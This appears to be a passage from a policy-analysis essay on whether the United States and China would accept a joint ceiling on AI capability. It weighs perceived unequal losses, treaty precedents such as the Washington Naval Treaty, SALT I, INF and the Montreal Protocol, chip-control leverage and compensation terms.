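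Labs can also pursue recursive self-improvement without calling it that. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which reported that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and MiniMax, which said in February that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the term, so official plans and company slogans may understate what a ceiling would stop.

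Many Chinese researchers have a different goal from the American labs. They think human-level intelligence requires a body, so that an AI system can act in the physical world and learn from the results. Qian expects this kind of learning to take much longer to achieve than automated coding, but it would make good use of China's factories and robots. A ceiling that lasted only a short time might barely affect this work, while a long one could stop China just as its industrial strengths began to matter most. An exemption for narrow robot software would probably not cover the work, because its aim is a general system.

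What China would lose depends just as much on the height of the ceiling. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports an impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but haven't accepted that superintelligence may follow. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone would take away little that they are consciously working towards, while a ceiling near today's level would stop their main project, building human-level AI.

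Chan's testimony suggests that Beijing might not mind giving up the race itself. But China could still lose a lot under a ceiling, because following U.S. advances would have given its hospitals and factories better tools.

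## How Washington and Beijing see the balance, and what that does to their willingness

Nobody knows the true costs of a ceiling, so each government will decide by what it believes, and the two sides start from different estimates of the gap between them. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two months earlier, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put the two countries' top models only 2.7 percent apart. Both estimates could be right, because the first is about chips and the second is about test scores. But someone who judges by chips will expect the United States to stay ahead for years, while someone who judges by test scores will expect China to catch up soon and will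 see a freeze as preventing that.

The real asymmetry is the difference between what the two countries would lose under a ceiling, and the perceived asymmetry is what each government thinks that difference is. Each government decides whether to sign based on its perception. The real losses matter later, when each country finds out what it has lost and has to decide whether to stay in the agreement.

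### Four combinations of belief

In the earlier example, a ceiling brings each country a safety benefit of 12 but costs one of them 10 and the other 4, for net gains of 2 and 8. If *k* measures how much a government cares about relative position, the country with the higher cost values the deal at 2 − 6*k* and signs only if *k* is below 1/3. The other values it at 8 + 6*k* and always signs. Each government's choice therefore depends on whether it believes its own cost is the higher one.

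| What the governments believe | United States signs | China signs |
|---|---|---|
| Each thinks it loses more | Only if *k* is below 1/3 | Only if *k* is below 1/3 |
| Each thinks it loses less | At any *k* | At any *k* |
| Both think the United States loses more | Only if *k* is below 1/3 | At any *k* |
| Both think China loses more | At any *k* | Only if *k* is below 1/3 |

If Washington and Beijing agree about which of them loses more from a ceiling, the other can compensate that country. If a deal would leave one country 8 units better off and the other 2, a transfer of 3 units leaves both with a gain of 5. But if each government thinks it loses more, each believes it is the one gaining only 2 and expects to receive the 3 units. If Washington paid them instead, it would by its own estimate be 1 unit worse off than with no deal, and Beijing would see its own payment the same way. Each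 would probably also take the other's demand for compensation as bad faith.

If each country thinks it loses less than the other, both sign easily, but at least one of them is wrong. If the United States turns out to be the one that loses 10, the value it puts on the agreement falls from 8 + 6*k* to 2 − 6*k*, and it may leave. The mistake could take years to become clear, since some losses, such as slower adoption of better models, arrive gradually.

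Public statements don't reliably reveal which row the two governments are in. A government that hopes for compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses, so both could complain loudly about a ceiling that each privately considered acceptable.

### Why eagerness arouses suspicion

A rival's enthusiasm for a deal is evidence about the deal. Suppose Washington thinks it equally likely that a ceiling favours China and that it favours the United States. It expects Beijing to push for the ceiling with a probability of 80 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. If Beijing does push, Washington should raise its estimate that the ceiling favours China from 50 to 80 percent:

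0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

With the costs above, Washington would have signed at any *k* before Beijing spoke. Afterwards it signs the same terms only if *k* is below about 0.9, and this change is rational.

A rival's eagerness for a ceiling is much weaker evidence that the terms favour it if the rival is plainly frightened of AI. A Chinese leadership that feared losing control of AI might push for a ceiling with a probability of 90 percent if the terms favoured China and 75 percent if they didn't. Washington's estimate of the probability that the terms favour China would then rise only to about 55 percent. So evidence that a government fears the technology makes its support for a limit easier to trust, especially when producing that evidence required a sacrifice. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher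 who resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks. His resignation is better evidence of fear than a speech by a chief executive.

By the same logic, if Beijing refused a ceiling, Washington should think it less likely that the terms favoured China. A government that understood this might hide its interest to get better terms, and if both governments did so, they could miss a deal they both wanted.

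American arguments for talking to Beijing can also make Chinese officials more suspicious. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July former American officials recommended AI safety talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may have helped to persuade sceptics in Washington, but an official in Beijing could take it as a reason to send only delegates who know very little about China's AI work.

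### The American side

The American debate intensified in the days after Amodei's September essay. On 13 September, President Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" raising scenarios that would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Trump also argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

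Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, although he accepted the need for guardrails. Two days later he said the country would lose its competitive edge to China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted the labs to be accountable for what they created, but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi quotes both men from Reuters.

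In their September remarks, Trump and Johnson were answering Americans who wanted American companies to slow down. Nobody in the argument denies that the United States would lose part of its lead if it slowed down and China did not. But a politician could consistently reject a unilateral slowdown and accept a verified ceiling on both countries. The remarks therefore show that Trump and Johnson thought an American slowdown would favour China, but not that they thought a joint ceiling would.

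Bessent's own statements also support different conclusions. In the same month he said that the Chinese could never get ahead while they copied American models. If so, a joint ceiling would at most let China catch up. That could still be a serious loss to someone who thinks, as Trump told reporters in Ireland, that "whoever wins with AI wins".

People who favour pacing also believe that the United States is ahead, but draw the opposite conclusion. Amodei thinks American companies can give up part of the lead to work on safety, but he would limit any slowdown to one that keeps the United States ahead. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Altman put less weight on keeping the lead. ABC News quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Trump and Amodei both think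 the United States is ahead but disagree about slowing down, so the perceived balance alone can't explain their positions. How much danger each of them sees probably explains more.

### Chinese officials and the Chinese press

The Chinese government has said little about who would lose from a limit. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate by calling for open and inclusive development of AI, and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" as obstacles to global governance. He was complaining about American motives but didn't reject limits as such. Xi Jinping said at the White House ten days later that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. By 28 September, Beijing was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China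 says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning of an "intelligence explosion" after which AI might pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and could endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest warning of existential danger to appear in a Chinese publication of such standing. But jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Such warnings would still make Chinese support for a ceiling less suspicious, because a leadership that publishes them has a reason to want a limit even on unfavourable terms.

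Press commentary is much blunter about the balance. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, told the Global Times that a company that finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down", but he expected no company to slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University, was more measured, warning that governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages, which is what a long freeze would do.

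The most detailed version of the argument is Li Yuhua's essay *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), which first appeared on a WeChat account and was carried by Huxiu, a commercial site. The title compares the slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argues that if China joins, it accepts rules that protect the American lead, and if it refuses, Americans will accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety. He expects the rules to depend on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American companies already have standards for much of this, and those standards could become the international template.

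Li doubts that fear is the main motive of the American companies. He notes that Anthropic promised in April to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, and was preparing to go public at a valuation that depended on very fast growth. Longer gaps between models would give Anthropic more time to earn money from each one. He says OpenAI needs a rest from an arms race that it cannot leave on its own. Elon Musk's xAI, which started late, would gain time to catch up.

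This last point is hard to reconcile with the rest of Li's argument. If a slower frontier helps xAI because xAI is behind, it could help Chinese companies for the same reason. The two claims are consistent only if the rules would hold China back in some way that they wouldn't hold back xAI. Amodei's plan would do this through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. So Li's objection is reasonable against Amodei's plan, but much weaker against a fixed ceiling that China could reach.

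Chinese commentators and Amodei agree that his form of pacing would favour the United States. This is the fourth row of the table, where both sides think China loses more and China needs compensation. If the American view is Trump's instead, each side thinks it loses more. Which case applies depends on which Americans are speaking and which limit they have in mind.

Beijing may also have a reason for reluctance unrelated to unequal losses. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expected Chinese authorities to answer that Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to slow it down. AI that builds its own successors did not appear imminent in China, so Beijing could regard the danger as an American problem. This is an opinion column, and work on self-improvement at Z.AI and other Chinese labs has already weakened its premise. But the incentive it describes is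 real, because an American slowdown that left China unrestricted would make both countries safer while only the United States bore the burden.

### Three summits and a dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. AI came up each time:

| Meeting | What it produced on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Plans for safety talks and a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
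| Washington, 24–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and undefined "guardrails" |
| Miami, mid-December | Planned for the G20 summit |

In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was in the lead, and that he doubted they would be having the same ones if China were that far ahead. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) presents the lead as the reason Washington can talk. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports Bessent as saying that the lead explains why Beijing is interested. These are separate claims, because a leader may feel secure enough to talk, while a follower may hope to restrain the leader or learn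 from it. Bessent has direct knowledge only of American motives, and he was speaking to an American audience that might have seen the talks as a sign of weakness.

The September summit created what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the talks are not specifically about systems that far exceed human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. However, the Chinese government's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which otherwise match closely.

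Neither leader had moved far towards a limit. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

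It isn't clear whether the dialogue has met since. The "next exchange" was due by November according to the White House text and in November according to the Chinese text. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted their September discussions as the first. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams had talked about AI in economic consultations just before the summit. On 17 November the session had not yet taken place, and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The accounts of Shenzhen describe an hour-long leaders' meeting but no separate session of the dialogue.

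Bessent had set out the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing but must reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

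Six days later, three days before the leaders met, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. To a Chinese reader of Huxiu, this would have looked like the trap Li described. Yet the meeting was still warm. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

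In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump then told NBC News that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". China's short published record of the meeting adds little.

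Bessent considered the agreement on military decisions one of the trip's main achievements. He said competition between the two countries would not affect it, and in the same interview called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An army can keep a human in charge of major operations however capable its AI becomes. Nothing the two governments have agreed so far, including hotlines, testing methods and human control of weapons, requires either country to give up a more capable model, so these agreements don't show how either would react to unequal losses.

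### Judging a proposal by its author

People may also value a proposal less simply because a rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues (1991) tested this in *The "Reactive Devaluation" Barrier to Conflict Resolution* by showing Americans a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons and then abolish the rest over about fifteen years. The terms were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and others that it came from unnamed strategy analysts.

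| Supposed author | Respondents who thought the plan even-handed or favourable to the United States |
|---|---:|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The plan scored 36 points lower when attributed to Gorbachev than when attributed to neutral analysts, and only 10 points higher when attributed to Reagan. Distrust of the rival therefore affected opinion of the plan much more than trust in the respondents' own president did. The plan really was Gorbachev's, and the researchers excluded anyone who had already heard of it.

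A second experiment by the same group took place at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa. The researchers described two compromises, which were to sell certain investments at once or to set a deadline for selling all of them if apartheid continued. Students thought less of whichever compromise they believed the university was about to adopt. When they expected the deadline, 85 percent rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession, compared with 40 percent when they expected the immediate sale and 69 percent when neither was imminent.

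*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Ifat Maoz, Ross and colleagues, 2002) later found the effect in a more bitter conflict. Jewish Israelis rated a real Israeli plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it.

Part of this may be sensible inference. People who can't judge a disarmament plan for themselves have good reason to ask why Gorbachev would propose it, just as Washington would ask why Beijing wanted a ceiling. The experiments don't fully separate such reasoning from plain dislike. Either way, the results suggest that a ceiling proposed by Anthropic would be at a disadvantage in Beijing from the start, as one proposed by Xi would be in Washington. The results for the unnamed analysts also suggest that a proposal from outside both countries might do considerably better.

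But the effect has limits. The respondents were ordinary members of the public, while negotiators have experts who can check the terms. Reagan and Gorbachev still signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles in 1987. Reactive devaluation is also not needed to explain the hostile Chinese articles, since they object to things Amodei actually wrote.

Surveys that ask directly about competition with other countries give mixed results. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) varied who gained and who lost from a trade policy. Americans generally put gains to their own country first. Among those who saw trade as a contest between nations, some even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. These people behave as if their *k* were high. They would probably like a ceiling better if they heard China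 would lose more from it, but the same news would make Beijing harder to persuade.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Respondents read about an AI arms race with China, then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated. A group that first read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation over military investment, while groups that read a nationalist message or an appeal to common humanity supported the two about equally. The survey was conducted in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and its questions didn't cover a capability limit or which country would lose more. Still, the results suggest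 that a vivid danger may change more minds among the public than an argument about who is ahead.

### Whether the perceived imbalance has mattered

Fear of losing ground to China has probably lowered American support for slowing down. Trump and Johnson both gave it as a reason, and even Amodei sees it as the main dilemma. But Trump also said that the dangers would not materialise, and that belief alone would be enough reason to refuse a ceiling. In the earlier example, where a disaster means a loss of 60, a leader who puts its probability at 5 percent expects a safety benefit of only 3. He would refuse a ceiling whether the United States stood to lose 10 from it or only 4. Persuading him that China would lose more wouldn't help unless he cared a lot about relative position.

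The belief in an American lead seems to have made Washington more willing to talk, if Bessent's account is sincere. It less clearly explains Trump's warmer tone in November. China was still roughly six months behind, as in September, so a change in the balance can't explain his move from leaving regulation as it was to "joint guardrails". In the meantime, the Republicans had lost the midterm elections and AI-assisted cyberattacks had increased. The move may also be smaller than it sounds, since Trump was already talking about guardrails in September.

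The belief that pacing favours the United States is common in the Chinese press, and it has made commentators hostile to the American proposals. The government has still agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and a rule on military decisions. Articles in the Global Times, a state newspaper, may reflect a line that officials find useful, but they don't commit Beijing to anything. Washington has not proposed a joint ceiling, so Beijing has not had to say whether it would accept one.

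Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A concrete offer would reveal more about what each government fears than more speeches would. Beijing should respond better to a ceiling it can reach than to a freeze if it mainly fears being kept in second place. If Washington's main fear is slowing down alone, it should be more open to any limit once inspectors can confirm that China is complying. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the business of the leaders' December meeting in Miami.

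## Treaty terms for unequal losses

Countries have often signed treaties under which one of them lost more than another. Four twentieth-century examples are relevant to an AI ceiling because in each case an objection to the imbalance affected what happened next.

### Battleships at 5:5:3

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60, because they believed that an attacking fleet had to be 50 percent stronger than the defender's. At 60 percent, the American fleet would be 67 percent larger than Japan's, but at 70 percent it would be only 43 percent larger.

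Japan accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan without better bases, so the promise gave Japan much of the security it wanted from extra ships. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

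The ratio lasted 14 years. The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so competition moved to cruisers. In 1930 Japan won better terms for smaller ships, including equality in submarines, but its navy still wanted parity in everything. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. It soon began building battleships nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. The ratio was only part of the reason Japan left, since its army had seized Manchuria in 1931 and opponents of cooperation with the West had gained power.

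China would be in Japan's position under a freeze. Japan's experience suggests that a rising country may accept second place for a while in return for security, but will ask for parity as it grows stronger. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a naval one, because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard that foreigners can watch, while a company can train a stronger model inside a building it already has. The closest equivalent to limiting battleship tonnage would be limiting chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain instead of hoping to find secret data centres. But capability could still rise with a fixed number of chips, because better algorithms get more out of each one.

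### Missile limits that looked unfair

The interim agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972, as part of SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years:

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Either country could replace old launchers with new submarine ones without raising its total, so the Soviet limit stayed 38 percent higher than the American one. Nixon accepted this because the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both and had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

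Senator Henry Jackson disliked the visible gap between American and Soviet force levels. Congress passed his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below Soviet levels. In 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers combined. That limit became the basis of SALT II, which the Senate never approved.

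Under an AI ceiling, the United States could keep an advantage in computing power that the treaty doesn't limit, as it kept its extra warheads under SALT I. Jackson's success suggests that legislators may ignore such advantages and compare the numbers in the text. A ceiling would pass his test of equal limits even if the United States lost its lead, while a freeze would fail a Chinese version of the test because it would hold China at a lower level. AI capability is also harder to compare than missile silos, which satellites could count in 1972. It has no agreed unit, so critics in each country could choose the measure that made the treaty look unfair to their own side.

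The INF Treaty of 1987 set an equal limit that required very unequal cuts. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them while the United States destroyed 846. Soviet officers objected to losing the Oka, which they said had too short a range to be covered. Moscow had also wanted the treaty to cover British and French missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev gave way on both points. But the missile count exaggerates what the Soviet Union lost, because the missiles it gave up could not reach most of the United States, while the American Pershing II missiles removed from West Germany in return could hit Soviet territory within minutes.

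A ceiling below the present American level would require unequal cuts, much as the INF Treaty did, if it made American companies delete their best models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the missile-site inspections of 1987 as evidence that rivals can check on each other. But Soviet and American inspectors could watch crews crush or burn the missiles, whereas a company that deleted a model could keep a copy on a few drives. Unequal cuts to existing models would therefore be far harder to verify than unequal limits on new training. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew because of a new Russian missile. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons, and two countries that limit AI would likewise have to worry about a third that had not agreed to the limits.

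The Cold War precedents may not appeal to the Chinese government. Townhall's opinion article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that an American who raised them at a meeting in Beijing was told that nuclear coordination "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but a Chinese official could still see it as something a declining power agrees to.

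### Paying countries to give up CFCs

Gan compares an AI pause to arms control and climate agreements, because a country that holds back alone is left exposed, but both countries benefit if they hold back together. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful environmental agreement of this type. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage, and that a ban would make refrigerators more expensive just as their citizens were starting to buy them.

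The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India still refused to join without money. The American government first opposed paying into a fund, which it saw as an expensive precedent, then dropped its objection. In 1990, the members created a fund to pay for converting factories, with $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if both countries joined. The fund has spent billions of dollars since then. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries stopped making almost all CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

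The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the best precedent for compensating the country that loses more from an AI ceiling, but the comparison is weak in two ways. Nobody can calculate what a country would have earned from a model that doesn't exist, the way an accountant can calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. CFCs also had substitutes, so a country that gave them up could still have refrigerators, but nothing would replace whatever only a stronger model could do.

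The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. A government that refused to join would have gone without the help offered for joining, and still would not have kept its old market.

### Throttling as a threat

Simon Goldstein and Salib similarly combine an offer with a threat. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want Washington to offer a deal that binds both countries and to be ready to threaten throttling to get it. Throttling could cover chips and chipmaking tools, or extend to ordinary trade.

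Public statements from both governments suggest that the offer at least addresses their complaints. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A mutual deal would answer that objection. China's state broadcaster said in a post that if Americans wanted to talk about rules, they first had to prove that the rules would be equally effective against their own companies. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes both statements and argues that new American laws and investigations have already met most of the Chinese demand.

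The threat matters most if China hopes that American companies will slow down anyway. In the invented example from the discussion of China's losses, finishing first is worth 100 to China, finishing level 70 and finishing second 40. If a purely American slowdown gave China a 60 percent chance of finishing first and a 40 percent chance of finishing second, carrying on would be worth 76, more than the 70 it would get from a ceiling that left the two countries level. If throttling cut its chance of finishing first to 40 percent, carrying on would be worth 64, and China would do better by accepting the ceiling.

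The same threat is much less useful for imposing a freeze. If the United States keeps racing, China's 10 percent chance of winning makes the race worth 46 to China, compared with 40 for a freeze. Even if throttling eliminated that chance, the race would still be worth 40, and China would have no reason to prefer the freeze. To make China prefer it, Washington would also have to do more than 6 units of damage to China's economy, or 1 or 2 units if chip restrictions had already cut the chance of winning close to zero. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right to attach the threat to a mutual deal, though a mutual deal can still keep China second.

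### How hard Washington could squeeze

American chip policy could probably slow China noticeably. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including a reversal of earlier permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, would give the United States twelve times China's compute in 2027, rather than six. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, halving China's compute would slow its research by about 29 percent. IFP had expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If China lost both, a sixfold American advantage would become about tenfold.

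But Washington has already begun tightening controls, with its November rule on chips abroad. A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it signs, they give it no reason to sign. Amodei's plan had this problem because it asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls together. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese reaction. To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to say exactly which restrictions it would lift and when, and a later president or Congress would have to honour that commitment.

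A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations recommends combining limited dialogue with maximum pressure because it rates China's willingness to make and keep serious AI safety commitments as low. Someone with this view could support throttling without wanting to trade it for anything. Wagman (2026), who used to work on international efforts against money laundering, has a better answer to distrust in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She argues that a deal needs cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that compliance is the rational choice. Throttling could serve as the penalty, but the deal would still need a way to detect cheating.

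### What China can cut off

The United States needs minerals that China controls. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Gallium goes into chips and military equipment. In 2025, Chinese restrictions on minerals helped make Washington back down in the trade war. In talks in May and June of that year, Beijing linked its rare earth controls to American chip restrictions and insisted that any deal include advanced memory chips, according to the consultancy RANE (2025).

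That October, the two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, said in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025) that such a standstill helped China catch up more than it helped the United States. He may be right, but the standstill also shows the difficulty with throttling, because Washington accepted terms he considered unfavourable to avoid something worse.

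ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has prepared for another trade conflict and now has more legal tools for retaliation and depends less on the American market. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 40 strategic technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Most exports would continue under licence. These controls seem to give China less leverage than controls on minerals, since American companies can do without Chinese AI technology more easily than without gallium.

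The day after Washington announced the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced it, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, the ministry instead extended its pause on mineral restrictions. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further. Xi also wants calm before a leadership congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how strictly Washington applies the rule.

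China will probably tolerate some throttling of chips, at least for now, but threatening its broader trade would be much riskier for Washington. Rhodium Group expects that the United States will never fully commit to strict controls, partly because it fears retaliation. If China loses 10 units from throttling and the United States loses 12 from Chinese retaliation, Beijing may doubt that Washington would go through with it. The threat of throttling would also weaken every year as China builds its own chip industry, and China's threat to retaliate would weaken as other countries open mines and refineries.

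Minerals could help enforce a treaty once both countries had signed it. A treaty is more stable if each country can punish the other for cheating than if only Washington can. Punishment works only if inspectors discover the cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

### What each side could offer instead

Threats lower the value of refusing a deal, while payments raise the value of accepting one. The four payments below affect different losses:

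| Term | Loss it offsets | Cost to the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits or older models | China's loss from staying behind | American companies lose some of their premium and the United States some of its lead |
| Easing chip controls | China's loss from having less AI work and catching up slowly | The United States loses part of its computing advantage |
| Unequal limits that narrow | America's loss from giving up its lead at once | China waits longer for parity |
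| Commitments not to exploit a lead | China's loss of security in second place | The United States gives up a chance to coerce its rivals |

Three of these terms compensate China, which suits a freeze or a pace limit that preserves the American lead. The United States may lose more under a ceiling that lets China catch up, and in that case China should compensate the United States. Beijing could guarantee a long-term supply of gallium, graphite and rare earths. It could easily break that promise, but American companies could build up stocks while the supply lasted.

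### Older models and shared gains

An American promise to share older models would be worth more to China under a freeze than while the frontier keeps advancing. If the frontier is advancing and China is six months behind, an offer of nine-month-old models gives it nothing better than it already has. Under a freeze, the United States would not replace its models with better ones, so all of them would qualify for sharing within nine months of signing. China would then catch up, and both countries would be capped at the American level.

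Handing over a model is credible because Washington can't take it back. For the same reason, the United States would lose a lot by handing one over as a first step if the treaty then failed. Giving China access through an American cloud service would be safer for Washington, but Beijing would know that its access could be cut off.

A more ambitious idea is to agree to share the gains from superintelligence before anyone knows who will build it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Both might prefer this to a gamble, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of getting all of them.

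Suppose a country values its share of the future at the square root of that share. If China thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning everything, it values that chance at 0.2, whereas it would value a guaranteed 20 percent share at 0.45. It would therefore accept a guaranteed share as small as 4 percent, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. If Washington thinks it has a 95 percent chance of winning, it would accept no less than about 90 percent, which leaves up to nearly 10 percent for China. A deal giving China between 4 and 10 percent would suit both, even though their estimates of their own chances add up to 115 percent.

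The difficulty is ensuring that the winner keeps its promise to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that the winner would no longer have any incentive to do so once superintelligence existed. A sharing deal would be more believable if the follower received something valuable early, such as shares in the leading companies or data centres on its own territory, but a country with overwhelming power could still seize them. A ceiling would make the promise much easier to believe because it prevents either country from gaining that kind of power, though it would also leave less to share.

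Sharing safety research requires the least sacrifice. The Center for American Progress wants both governments to declare that the latest work on keeping AI under control should be public. It argues that these methods give no lasting competitive advantage. It also argues that American publication might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could make their open-weight models safer. Publishing is also immediately credible. It would do little to offset what China loses by staying behind, but it would help Chinese labs meet the safety conditions of a moving ceiling.

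### Chips as payment

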